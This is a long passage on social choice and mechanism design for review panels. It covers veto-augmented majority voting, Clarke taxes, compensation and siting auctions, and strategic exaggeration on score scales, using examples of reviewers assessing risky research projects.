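Under majority rule, reviewers who vote sincerely almost never stop a bad project, because at least three of them would have to find the same flaw. Strategic reviewers can do better only if those who found nothing vote no at random 37% of the time, so that a no from someone who found the flaw has a chance of changing the result. This also blocks many good projects. The three-option vote lets a reviewer who finds the flaw veto the project alone, although 59% of bad projects still pass because nobody finds it.

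A unanimity rule would do equally well here. The separate "no" becomes useful when reviewers may have either mild or serious doubts, as in the example with normally distributed errors. With the three-option vote, the five reviewers in that example should vote yes if their estimate is above about zero, no if it is between zero and about −2, and veto if it is lower. The average error rate is then 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for a majority vote and 6.6% for the best veto bar without a "no" option. The "no" option also lets reviewers keep the veto for much worse cases, because the veto bar falls from −1.14 to about −2.

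But the three-option vote cannot combine reviewers' serious doubts. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein point out that people often miss how strongly two weak signals of a rare event support each other. Suppose one project in a thousand is disastrous, and two reviewers each see a warning sign that is 30 times as likely in a disastrous project as in a safe one. Either sign alone raises the chance of disaster to 3%, but both together raise it to 47%. If each reviewer thinks 3% is too low for a veto and votes no, the project still passes when the other three reviewers vote yes. Discussion or numerical estimates could reveal the problem that the vote count misses.

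### The two dominance results

Bouton and colleagues judge the rules by how often they reach the decision a fully informed panel should want. By their standard, a panel should approve a project only if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. In this model, a project meets that standard only if it is good and the panel contains no private-value reviewers.

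By that standard, the three-option vote does at least as well as unanimity and majority rule, whatever the panel size, the strength of the readings or the chance that a reviewer has private values. It does better than unanimity unless an adverse reading is decisive. It also does better than majority rule, except when everyone is certain to have common values and adverse readings are too weak for anyone to use the veto.

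The proof uses a theorem by Andrew McLennan that when players share the same goal, the strategies that best achieve it are always an equilibrium. Reviewers with three options can copy any behaviour that was possible with two, so their best equilibrium can't be worse. Private-value reviewers don't change this result, because they veto anyway and the common-value reviewers disregard that case.

The other result is that reviewers who already know their own types and readings never expect to do worse under the three-option vote than under unanimity, and some expect to do better unless an adverse reading is decisive. Private-value reviewers lose nothing because they keep their veto. A panel that already uses unanimity should therefore be able to switch without giving any member a reason to object.

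The case against majority rule depends much more on the Pareto standard. Suppose the three reviewers with 70% accuracy each have a 10% chance of being a private-value type. The table shows how often each rule is right, first by the Pareto standard and then if the panel only wants to approve good projects and refuse bad ones.

| Rule | Right by the Pareto standard | Right about the project's quality |
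|---|---|---|
| Three-option vote | 84% | 71% |
| Majority | 77% | 76% |
| Unanimity | 77% | 63% |

The three-option vote beats unanimity on both measures, but it beats majority rule only if one reviewer's private objection is a good enough reason to refuse a project. Whether it is matters more for larger panels. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of being a private-value type, a panel of five has a 23% chance of including at least one, and a panel of twenty has a 64% chance. Bouton and colleagues count every resulting refusal as correct, but a funder might consider these refusals gridlock.

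### Where the rule falls short

Even by the Pareto standard, the three-option vote is not always optimal. In the five-reviewer table, it makes the best use of the readings when *r* is between 1.6 and 2.8 or is at least 16. At other values of *r*, reviewers vote at random some of the time, which loses information. This loss disappears as the panel grows. A three-reviewer panel also avoids much of it, because the sincere range extends up to *b*², the point at which a reading becomes decisive.

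Changing the number of yes votes needed can also help. For any strengths of evidence, some threshold makes sincere voting best for common-value reviewers. Bouton and colleagues describe a two-round system that can find it. Each reviewer first proposes a threshold. If all the proposals match, the panel votes using that threshold, and otherwise it requires unanimity. This system has an optimal equilibrium but also many bad ones, and Bouton and colleagues prefer the simpler veto rule in practice.

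The published version, *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018), studies majority rules with veto power. It finds them Pareto superior to the commonly used unanimity rules, and efficient in a broad class of situations when judged before voters receive their private information. According to Mapping Ignorance's summary, *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018), every problem studied in the article has at least one efficient veto rule. To choose the right one, a panel would still need some idea of how reliable its reviewers are.

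These models assume that reviewers get their readings without effort, but real reviewers have to decide how closely to study a project. Bouton and colleagues say it is unclear how a veto affects this effort. A reviewer has less reason to study the project if they expect a colleague to veto it anyway, but more reason if they could stop it alone.

Discussion could make the separate veto option less important. Duggan and Martinelli note that if reviewers share the same goals and have only two possible readings, a single non-binding straw vote is enough to share all their information, so they could reach the best decision under unanimity too. Full sharing is harder when evidence is subtle, or when reviewers disagree enough about how bad each kind of mistake is. Bouton and colleagues report that the three-option vote still dominates unanimity when reviewers disagree in this way. In *Judging the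 jury vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

A veto can also make discussion more honest. Under majority rule, a private-value reviewer has a reason to claim the evidence is unfavourable, because persuading colleagues is the only way to stop the project. With a veto, the same reviewer can truthfully report favourable evidence and still block the project. Bouton and colleagues find that full information sharing is possible under unanimity and the three-option vote, but not under majority rule.

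Their model has no reviewers who always want approval, though it is easy to imagine them on a company's release panel. If one of three reviewers always votes yes and the other two vote according to their own judgment, which is right 70% of the time, a bad project passes 51% of the time because it needs only one more yes. The other two can reduce this to 9% by vetoing whenever they judge a project bad, but good projects then pass 49% of the time instead of 91%.

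The model also doesn't account for a panel that somebody has captured. *When consensus acquits* argues that if capture is possible, unanimous agreement can be less trustworthy than a verdict with some dissent. The third option might help outsiders notice capture, since a panel that never records even a "no" may deserve a closer look.

### Why an abstain option is not enough

Letting reviewers abstain doesn't fix a unanimity rule if the only requirement is that nobody votes against the project. Abstaining then has the same effect as voting yes, because neither stops the project and the project needs neither to pass. Bouton and colleagues therefore treat this system, often called consensus, as strategically equivalent to unanimity. NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur both use it.

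Abstentions affect the outcome only if the project also needs a minimum number of yes votes. If yes votes must outnumber abstentions, the rule is equivalent to the three-option vote, with "abstain" meaning "no" and "no" meaning "veto".

One reviewer supports Project A and four have no opinion, so it passes by consensus if those four abstain, but fails if yes votes must outnumber abstentions. A panel that requires only one yes vote has a champion rule with a veto, and a panel that requires a yes from everyone has unanimity. The theory favours requiring a majority or more, but it assumes that all reviewers' judgements are about equally reliable. A panel looking for unusual ideas that only one specialist can appreciate may want to require fewer yes votes.

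The European Union has a version of this system for its common foreign and security policy, where decisions normally require unanimity. The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced "constructive abstention" in 1997. EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* gives the example of a proposal to condemn the actions of a non-EU country. A government with reservations can abstain and make a formal declaration. It then doesn't have to apply the decision, but accepts that the decision commits the EU.

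Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a decision fails if the governments that abstain with a declaration represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population. Bouton and colleagues see this as close to the three-option vote, and suggest that the EU wanted to protect national interests without losing the information in members' votes. But an abstention without a declaration doesn't count towards these thresholds, so it still works like a yes. Under the rules on suspending a member state's rights in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, abstentions also don't prevent a decision from being adopted.

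A country that abstains constructively is exempt from applying the decision but must not obstruct the countries that do. A panel member who abstains on whether to publish a dangerous method cannot be exempted in the same way, because nobody could opt out of the resulting harm.

### Is a safety reviewer a private-value voter?

A private-value reviewer in this model would refuse a project even if it were certainly good. But most safety reviewers would presumably approve a project if somebody showed them that the danger was not real, so their objections are evidence about the project.

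Some safety reviewers share their colleagues' values but know more. The specialist in the previous section is right 95% of the time, while the four colleagues are each right 60% of the time. The specialist's judgment outweighs the other four combined, so the specialist should veto whenever their own assessment is against the project. If the others know this, they do best to vote yes whatever they think and leave the decision to the specialist. The panel is then right 95% of the time, but an approval with five yes votes reflects only one person's judgment.

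Other safety reviewers see the same evidence as their colleagues but worry more about a wrong approval. If one of them sits on the earlier panel of three with 70% accuracy, and considers a wrong approval ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, that reviewer will refuse a project when the chance that it is bad exceeds 9%. Assuming the other two vote sincerely, the reviewer should veto after an adverse reading, because the chance is 30% even if both colleagues vote yes. After a favourable reading, the reviewer should vote no, so that the project passes only if both colleagues support it, in which case the chance that it is bad is 7%. Colleagues would therefore be wrong to infer an adverse reading from the "no" vote.

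If the reviewer considers a wrong approval a hundred times as bad, the limit falls to 1%, and even three favourable readings are not enough. This reviewer vetoes every project, as a private-value reviewer would, but better evidence could still change the decision.

For safety reviewers who can be persuaded, the case for a veto therefore depends more on how strong their evidence is and how serious a mistake would be than on protecting a minority's interests. A panel could ask them to veto a project only if they would still refuse it after learning that most of their colleagues had studied it and voted yes. Reviewer 5 might well meet that standard on project B, but a −1 on project C is only a reason to vote no. The panel should also ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. The applicant can use the answer to decide what to test or fix, but an objection that would stand whatever the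 evidence gives the panel no information about the project.

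## What the economics of public bads says about vetoes, taxes and compensation

A person usually pays nothing to use a veto, so a veto does not show how much harm that person expects. Economists have studied two ways of attaching money to objections, which are charging people who change a group's decision and paying people whom the decision harms. Both ideas come from cases where people report harm to themselves, as a factory's neighbours might. Expert reviewers mostly report harm to others, and some of the economists' results depend on whose harm is being reported.

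### A tax on changing the decision

The best-known charge is the pivot mechanism, or Clarke tax. Clarke (1971) proposed it in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* as a way to decide how much of a shared good to supply, and Theodore Groves independently discovered a similar scheme. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explain how it works for a choice between two options. For a project, each person reports what it is worth to them in money, using a negative number if it would harm them, and the project passes if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes everyone else, as measured by the others' reports.

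Suppose a project is worth +50 to one person, +20 to another and −60 to a third. The total is +10, so it passes.

| Person | Value | Total without this person | Tax | Position after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supporter | +50 | −40 | 40 | +10 |
| Second supporter | +20 | −10 | 10 | +10 |
| Harmed party | −60 | +70 | 0 | −60 |

The project would have failed without either supporter, so both pay. The harmed party changed nothing and pays nothing, but also receives nothing.

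If the harm is 80 instead of 60, the total is −10 and the project fails. It would have passed by 70 without the objector, so the objector pays 70 for blocking it. This leaves the objector 10 better off than if the project had gone ahead, but 70 worse off than if nobody had proposed it. Tideman and Tullock describe the objector's right as "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention", which means the objector is entitled to whatever the others would have chosen, even if that is not the status quo.

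Telling the truth is the best strategy because nobody can influence their own price. The supporters' reports add up to 70, so blocking the project costs 70 whatever harm the objector claims. An objector who would lose 60 but claims 80 blocks the project and pays 70 to avoid a loss of 60. If the objector would lose 80 but claims only 60, the project goes ahead and the objector loses 80 to save 70. The same reasoning applies to the supporters, and it holds whatever the others report. Without the tax, either side could win by reporting a larger number.

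The guarantee covers only people who act alone. Suppose two objectors would each lose 10, while the supporters would still gain 70. If each objector claims a harm of 100, the project fails. It would also have failed with only one of these claims, so neither objector pays any tax. Tideman and Tullock admit that coalitions can exploit the process, though they suspect it is less vulnerable than most voting methods. Coalitions would form easily in a small panel whose members know each other well.

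### Why nobody can hand the money back

Giving the tax money to the harmed party would reward exaggeration, even though it seems fair. In the first example, the supporters pay 50 in total and the harmed party loses 60. If the harmed party claimed a loss of 69, the project would still pass, and the taxes would rise to 49 and 19. The harmed party would then collect 68 and gain 8 overall.

Tideman and Tullock conclude that the group must waste the money or give it to people who don't vote. They suggest, for example, that two communities could swap their proceeds. In a large group, one person's report rarely changes the result, so there is little money to dispose of. Tideman and Tullock estimate that if Americans voted this way on the annual federal budget, the taxes would total about $2,000 for the whole country. Hellwig (2021) proves in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*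 that the surplus shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

A panel of three or five people doesn't have this advantage. The taxes in the first example total 50, five times the project's net benefit of 10, so the three people are together 40 worse off than under the status quo.

Other schemes can balance the budget by basing payments on a report's *expected* effect on other people. But the organiser has to know what the participants believe about each other, and some participants would be better off staying out. Hellwig shows that with more than two participants, no scheme that treats them all alike can always make the efficient choice, balance its budget and give people a reason to report honestly whatever those beliefs are.

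### Why the tax suits salaried reviewers badly

If the five reviewers used this rule for the three example projects, A and C would pass and B would fail. Nobody would pay for A or C. For B, only reviewer 5 would pay, and the amount would be 4 because the other reviewers' estimates add up to +4. Reviewer 5 would therefore be paying for a warning that prevented harm to somebody else.

A tax paid out of reviewers' salaries also measures how much they value the outcome, rather than how much harm the project would do. Suppose a project would do $10 million of damage to strangers. A conscientious reviewer might give up $500 to stop it, while a colleague expects to earn $1,000 in consulting fees if it goes ahead. Both report honestly, the project passes, and the colleague pays a $500 tax. The rule correctly selects the outcome that the two reviewers value more, but the strangers' loss counts only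 to the extent that a reviewer cares about it.

If the employer refunds the tax, objecting is free again. The panel could instead charge points from a yearly allowance, so that each objection reduces the reviewer's influence over other projects. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace a line from the Clarke tax to quadratic voting, which charges voters in proportion to the square of the number of votes they cast. Points might discourage trivial objections, but a reviewer who correctly identifies several dangerous projects in one year could run out of them. There is also no obvious way to convert points into harm to the public.

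The tax also gives people little reason to study the question. Tideman and Tullock concede that further research is usually not worthwhile for voters, which is also true under majority rule. A panel, by contrast, pays reviewers to do that research.

### When everyone harmed must consent

The pivot mechanism can leave a harmed party unprotected. Tideman and Tullock give the example of a vote to demolish somebody's house and build a park, which passes if other people value the park more than the owner values the house. They expect voters to want constitutional limits on such proposals, perhaps requiring reasonable compensation. A stronger protection is to give everyone who would be harmed a veto and require the project's backers to buy their consent.

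*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) describes the problem studied in *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989). A firm wants to run a polluting factory in a town where each resident has a right to a clean environment. The firm must compensate every resident, so residents overstate their harm to get more money. In a large town, the firm cannot pay them all and still make a profit.

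Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove a similar result for any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. As the number of people grows, the probability of an efficient "yes" falls to zero, sometimes even when everybody knows that "yes" is efficient. This contradicts a common reading of the Coase theorem, that people who can bargain easily will reach the efficient outcome through side payments.

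The results depend on several assumptions. Each person knows only their own gain or loss, which is independent of everyone else's. People agree only if they expect to be at least as well off as under the status quo. The payments must come from the project's proceeds, and nobody can opt out of the project's effects.

Suppose each resident is equally likely to lose 100 or nothing if a factory opens, and the factory earns 75 per resident. The average harm is 50, so in a large town the factory is almost certainly worth opening. But a harmed resident won't agree for less than 100, and an unharmed resident can pretend to be harmed. If the factory always opens, it has to pay everybody 100, which it can't afford.

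The organiser can discourage false claims by refusing the factory when too many people claim harm, so that a resident who lies risks losing the payment. For the factory to break even on average, one extra claim must reduce the chance of opening by at least 40%. This is feasible in a town of three, where one claim often decides the outcome, but in a town of a hundred it is possible only if the factory hardly ever opens.

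| Residents | Chance that opening is worthwhile | Highest possible chance that it opens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 5 | 81% | 64% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 31% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

Whether residents overstate or understate the harm depends on who holds the right. If the firm is entitled to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and each of them understates the harm in the hope that the neighbours will pay. Neeman proposes dividing the right, so that the firm may produce up to a certain level and the residents may block anything above it. The temptation to overstate the harm then counteracts the temptation to understate it. Neeman shows that a well-chosen level can make an efficient voluntary agreement possible in some cases, and that in others an arbitrator would need only a little coercion. A panel could imitate this by making a limited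 pilot the default, but the incentives balance only if one side pays the other.

Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, reaches a related conclusion about public goods without assuming that the provider knows how likely each case is. The provider seeks profit and gives priority to the cases where it would earn least. As the population grows with the cost per person fixed, the probability that it supplies the good becomes negligible unless nearly everyone values the good highly.

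### When harms rise and fall together

Independence is a strong assumption for a public bad. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of factories that emit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. When scientists discovered the damage, many people presumably revised their opinion of such factories at the same time. If harms are correlated in this way, an organiser can check each resident's report against the others.

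In Pesendorfer's scheme, a resident who claims harm receives money only if everybody else claims harm too. Suppose the town again has a hundred residents, but the share harmed is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If the factory always opens, each harmed resident gets 5,050 when all hundred claim harm and nothing otherwise. A harmed resident has about a 2% chance of being paid, which is worth 100 on average. An unharmed resident who lies has only a 0.02% chance, worth 1. Because lying gains so little, preventing false claims adds only 1% to the cost of compensating the real harm, whereas it doubles the cost when harms are independent.

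Pesendorfer proves that when harms are correlated, a large group can reach the efficient decision if the budget has to balance only on average. If it must balance every time, the probability of going ahead still doesn't fall to zero. But few towns would accept the scheme in the example, because the harmed residents would usually get nothing, and about one time in a hundred the organiser would owe 505,000 on a factory that earns 7,500.

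These schemes also need accurate information about what people believe. Neeman (2004) points out that they work fully only if a person's beliefs about other people reveal their own preferences. Two residents with the same opinion of their neighbours' losses would respond identically to a bet on the neighbours' reports, even if one suffers badly from the pollution and the other doesn't mind it. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) likewise describes such bets as fragile, although it describes correlation between people's values for a public good as likely in practice.

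### Auctions for unwanted facilities

A waste plant benefits a whole region but harms the community that hosts it. Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick (1985), in *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities*, show why the Clarke tax handles this badly. In their example of three communities, the rule places the plant in community 2, which loses 5, while communities 1 and 3 gain 4 and 7, for a net regional gain of 6. But communities 1 and 3 each pay a tax of 9 for affecting the choice of site, and community 2 gets no compensation, so all three would rather have no plant.

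They propose an auction in which each community names the payment it would need to host the plant, and the lowest bidder hosts it. Each other community pays its own bid divided by the number of non-host communities. A high bid therefore protects a community from hosting for too little, but raises what it pays if the plant goes elsewhere. A cautious community can choose a bid that leaves it equally well off either way. Community 1 would bid 8, and community 2 would bid 6 and win. Community 2 would receive 6 for a loss of 5, and community 1 would pay 4 for a gain of 4. However, the payments exceed the compensation, and returning the surplus would again distort the bids.

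Minehart and Neeman (2002), in *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities*, remove the surplus by setting the compensation at the second-lowest bid and dividing it among the communities according to how much waste each produces. Suppose three communities produce equal amounts, and hosting would cost them 30, 60 and 90. If they bid honestly, the first hosts the plant and receives 20 from each of the others. The second community could save money by bidding below 60, since its bid sets the compensation. But if it bid too low, it would have to host the plant for less than its cost of 60. Minehart and Neeman argue that this risk keeps bids close to true costs, and that the possible gain from underbidding is small when there are many communities.

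*Low-Bid Auction Versus High-Bid Auction For Siting Noxious Facilities* compares simpler auctions for two cities. It corrects an earlier calculation and finds the high-bid auction, where the lower bidder hosts the facility but is paid the higher bid, far superior. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* finds that efficient schemes still exist under reasonable assumptions when harm also spills over a community's borders, but the payments they require often conflict with common views about how to compensate communities for environmental costs.

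Compensation has a poor record in practice. Minehart and Neeman report that developers tried to site six hazardous waste facilities in Massachusetts between 1981 and 1990 under new incentive-based laws, and failed every time. One company wrote off $16 million after failing to find a site for a $42 million incinerator. In a survey of several Massachusetts towns, safety inspections and measures to protect groundwater reduced opposition more consistently than cash, jobs or guaranteed property values.

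These auctions choose a site for something the region has already decided it wants, whereas a panel usually has to decide whether to approve a project at all. The harm from publishing an attack method also has no host community that the beneficiaries could compensate. An auction could at most help a funder choose among laboratories willing to run the same hazardous experiment, and only if the danger were confined to the laboratory's surroundings.

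### Residents and expert reviewers

Minehart and Neeman assume that communities' losses may be correlated, but that learning about another community's loss doesn't change one's own. This is the assumption that matters most for review panels. A resident kept awake by a factory is the best authority on how much the noise bothers them. But Reviewer 5 is estimating what attackers would do to other people with the method in project B, so a colleague's evidence could change the estimate.

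Residents' and reviewers' reports therefore have to be combined differently. Five residents who each report a harm of 10 lose 50 in total. Five reviewers who each estimate a project's total harm at 10 have given the same figure five times, which makes it more credible but no larger. A rule that approves any project with a positive total still works if the reviewers' estimates are added up, because their sum and average have the same sign. But a compensation fund based on that sum would be five times too big.

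The pivot mechanism no longer guarantees honesty after this change. Suppose the five reviewers have equally reliable information and all care about the project's true value as much as the public does. Their average estimate for project B is −1.2, so blocking it prevents an expected loss of 1.2, but reviewer 5 would have to pay a tax of 4. Reviewer 5 would therefore do better to understate the danger and let the project through. Dividing the tax by five would solve the problem in this case, but not if reviewer 5's estimate were −6, because the average would then be −0.4 and the tax of 0.8 would exceed the expected loss. Reviewers who share the public's values already want the right decision, so the tax only discourages them from changing the outcome.

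Rob's explanation for exaggerated claims also does not apply to reviewers, because nobody compensates them for approving a project. The payment that makes a resident's consent fair would be a bribe if it went to a safety reviewer. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a similar case, in which environmentalists went to court over a $1.6 billion coal power plant in Wyoming that threatened the surrounding environment. They turned down $15 million because it looked like a bribe, but later settled for a $7.5 million trust fund that could be spent only on preserving a stretch of river where whooping cranes and other migratory birds live. The environmentalists were speaking for the birds, much as a reviewer speaks for the public, and they accepted half as much money once it went towards reducing the harm.

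Part of the hold-out problem still remains if a reviewer can trade a veto for something else. A reviewer who wants stricter safeguards has a reason to overstate the danger until the applicant agrees to them, and another might drop an objection in exchange for a colleague's support on a different project. Panels can limit this by asking reviewers to say in advance which safeguards would resolve their objection, and why.

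Extra vetoes also make approval less likely on a panel of honest reviewers, but for a different reason than in Rob's town. In the town, each additional resident reduces the effect of any one person's claim on the outcome, which makes exaggeration safer. On the panel, the cause is the unilateralist's curse, which payments can't correct.

Correlation helps Pesendorfer's organiser, and reviewers' estimates are correlated, but his payments would be harmful on a panel because they reward a claim of harm only when everyone makes the same claim. Reviewer 5 would receive nothing for being the only person to notice the danger in project B, even though the panel needs that report most. Any bonus for agreeing with colleagues has the same defect.

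The argument from consent supports a veto for the people who would suffer the harm, because the veto protects something that is theirs. It doesn't support one for a reviewer who is outvoted on project B, since the reviewer loses nothing they own. If a project threatens a few identifiable people, such as a laboratory's neighbours, the panel can ask them directly and offer protection or compensation. It should record their claims separately from the experts' estimates of the risk. Those estimates can be mistaken, and the experts have no authority over how much the neighbours mind the risk.

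That approach is impossible when the harm could reach millions of people. Collecting their consent would be impractical, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result suggests that giving each of them a veto would block almost everything, including projects whose benefits far outweigh their harms. Someone has to estimate the harm for them. The panel then has to judge that estimate by the evidence for it, because the reviewer who supplied it has neither paid to object nor suffered the loss.

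## How reviewers misreport on scales that go below zero

Most panels cannot tax or compensate their reviewers, so they need a way to weigh objections without money. One option is to score projects on a scale that runs below zero and approve any project whose average is above a bar. This lets reviewers record harm, but on a small panel one reviewer's lowest score is often enough to veto a project by pulling its average below the bar. Reviewers may therefore have reasons to give that score to projects they only mildly dislike, or to avoid giving it to projects they think are dangerous.

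### When the lowest score is a veto

Suppose *n* reviewers score a project from −*M* to +*M*, and it passes if the average is above *t*. If one reviewer gives −*M*, the average is at most (*n* − 2)*M*/*n*, even if all the others give +*M*. One reviewer can therefore veto any project if that maximum is not above *t*, which is the case on panels of up to 2*M*/(*M* − *t*) members.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has used a scale from −5 to +5 and a bar of 2.9 for its grants. With that scale and bar, a single −5 keeps the average score below the bar on any panel of four or fewer, whatever the other reviewers give. On a panel of five, the other four must average more than 4.875 to clear the bar, so if scores are whole numbers, they must all give +5.

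| Panel size | Average the others must exceed if one reviewer gives 0 | Average the others must exceed if one reviewer gives −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.35 | Impossible |
| 4 | 3.87 | Impossible |
| 5 | 3.63 | 4.88 |
| 6 | 3.48 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| 20 | 3.05 | 3.32 |

The bar is so high that even indifference counts heavily against a project. On a panel of three, a project that two reviewers rate at +4 fails if the third gives it a 0. Many projects that fail with a −5 would therefore have failed even if that reviewer had given a 0.

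If the bar is zero instead, a −5 is a veto only on a panel of two. With a bar of 2.9, two reviewers who both give −5 can block a project on any panel of up to nine. If attendance varies, a reviewer may gain a veto when two colleagues are away and lose it when they return. A panel that wants a veto would do better to write one into its rules. A panel of four that doesn't want one could end its scale at −3, since one −3 and three +5s average 3, which is above the 2.9 bar. Reviewers would then have less room to distinguish minor harm from severe harm.

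### Why scores move to the ends of the scale

Reviewers can influence an average by exaggerating. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that a member who thinks the other estimates are too high can pull the average down by reporting a lower figure than they believe.

*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models players who each have a target and want the average to land as close to it as possible. If the targets all differ and everyone knows them, at most one player in equilibrium reports anything other than an extreme. That player gets exactly the average they wanted, but usually by misreporting too.

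When reviewers know only what average score they themselves want, they exaggerate in inverse proportion to their influence on it. Suppose five equally weighted reviewers use a scale from −5 to +5, and each thinks the averages the others want are equally likely to be anywhere on it. Each reviewer then multiplies their real opinion by five, so anyone whose opinion is above +1 or below −1, which covers 80% of possible opinions, gives the highest or lowest score. Adding reviewers to dilute one person's extreme score gives everyone a reason to exaggerate more.

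The incentive is even simpler if reviewers care only about whether the project passes. They can never lose by giving +5 when they want approval or −5 when they want refusal, so a −5 shows that a reviewer opposes the project but not how much harm they expect. If everyone scores this way, the average is above 2.9 only when more than 79% of the panel supports the project. A panel of five then needs at least four supporters, and a panel of three or four must be unanimous.

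Exaggeration can also reverse a decision. Suppose the scale runs from −10 to +10, a project passes if its scores add up to more than zero, and reviewer 2 thinks project B is worth +1 instead of 0. The honest total is −5, so B fails. If everyone with an opinion exaggerates, B gets two scores of +10 and one of −10, and passes with a total of +10. Reviewer 5 can't offset the higher scores, because their honest score was already −10.

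One extreme score can also outweigh nearly all the others. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example with 99 voters and a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-eight voters rate candidate A one point above candidate B, but the last scores A at 0 and B at 100, so B wins by two points in total. This may be reasonable if the last voter really feels that strongly, but a voter who was exaggerating would submit the same ballot.

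Reviewers do not always have a reason to exaggerate. If they have common values and are all equally well informed, distorting the average would hurt everyone. *Preference Intensity Representation* finds that in large elections, two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent if they offer the same extreme ballots, whatever milder ballots they allow. The result does not hold for small electorates, so intermediate scores may still matter on a panel.

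A specialist is an exception. In the earlier example, the specialist's errors had one-sixth the standard deviation of the others'. The best estimate weights each score inversely to the square of its standard deviation, so the specialist's score should count 36 times as much as any colleague's. If the panel weights all scores equally, the specialist can correct this only by exaggerating. An extreme score may therefore come from the best-informed person on the panel, and a chair who discounts all extreme scores would lose that information.

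### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless one voter always decides. The theorem does not apply when the only outcomes are approval and refusal. Majority rule then gives reviewers no reason to misreport, because voting no never helps a reviewer who wants approval.

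*The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2020) describes all the truthful rules for two outcomes. If nobody is indifferent, each rule is defined by a list of groups whose support is enough for approval. The only restriction is that adding a supporter to such a group must never block approval. Majority rule, unanimity, the champion rule and a majority vote with a veto for one safety officer all qualify. On a finite panel, these rules also prevent coalitions from gaining by misreporting, which the Clarke tax does not.

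The rules are more complicated when voters can be indifferent. Under one truthful rule, the panel goes down a fixed list of members, and the first who is not indifferent decides. Another truthful rule approves a project if its supporters outnumber its opponents. It approves project A by one to zero and project C by four to one, but rejects project B, which has one supporter and one opponent.

If a rule passes or fails projects on reviewers' scores alone, it can't take the size of a harm into account without giving some reviewers a reason to lie. Suppose that with the other scores fixed, a project would pass if reviewer 5 gave −1 and fail if reviewer 5 gave −10. A reviewer whose honest score was −1 could then block the project by reporting −10. To remove that incentive, the rule has to give both scores the same effect. A panel that wants severity to matter has to tolerate some exaggeration,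 unless reviewers must give something up to object strongly or the panel has other evidence to check their objections against.

The same reasoning applies to the three-option vote. Reviewers who are certain they want a project refused should always veto it, because a "no" might not be enough to block it. The "no" option is useful only to reviewers who might change their minds if they knew what their colleagues knew.

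"Truthful" also has a narrow meaning here, because the theorem takes each reviewer's preference as fixed. A unanimity rule is truthful in this sense, even though reviewers who share a goal but have different evidence sometimes vote yes under that rule when their own evidence is against the project.

The theorem applies when a panel adds a third outcome, such as approval with safeguards. A reviewer who prefers refusal but expects to lose might then vote for safeguards instead. A voting rule can still give reviewers no reason to misreport if each has an ideal level of strictness and always prefers options closer to it. A reviewer who thinks weak safeguards are worse than none, because they give false reassurance, doesn't fit this pattern.

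The theorem also doesn't show that manipulation is common or easy. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that voters may have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know each other's preferences or which rule the organisers will use. But members of a small panel who have worked together for years probably know both.

### Medians and trimmed averages

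If a panel uses the median, or middle score, instead of the average, a reviewer whose score is already above the median can't raise the median by scoring higher. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* points out that, as a result, a reviewer who only wants to move the median towards their own rating does best by reporting that rating honestly.

*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) describes a wider family of rules that add fixed "phantom" scores to the real ones and take the median of them all. With five reviewers and four phantoms at the bottom of the scale, the result is the lowest real score. Moving one phantom to the top gives the second-lowest real score, and putting two at each end gives the ordinary median. A panel can therefore place the phantoms to set how many objectors it takes to stop a project. If it approves only projects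 whose lowest real score is above −2, it is using the veto with a threshold described in an earlier section.

The ordinary median limits the effect of exaggerated scores, but it can also hide a lone warning. Projects A and B both have a median of zero, and reviewer 5's −10 has no more effect than another zero would. A trimmed average, used in many sports, drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. It also gives both projects zero, because it discards the champion's score along with the objector's. Both methods therefore bring back the problem that negative scores were supposed to solve.

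Medians can also contradict each other when a panel scores benefit and harm separately. Suppose three reviewers make these estimates:

| | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Reviewer 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Reviewer 3 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | +2 |

A panel's median harm score can exceed its median benefit score even when its median net value is positive. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves that for all but simple sets of questions, no rule can always give consistent answers while resisting manipulation and treating both reviewers and questions even-handedly. A panel can avoid the contradiction by agreeing in advance to decide by net value alone.

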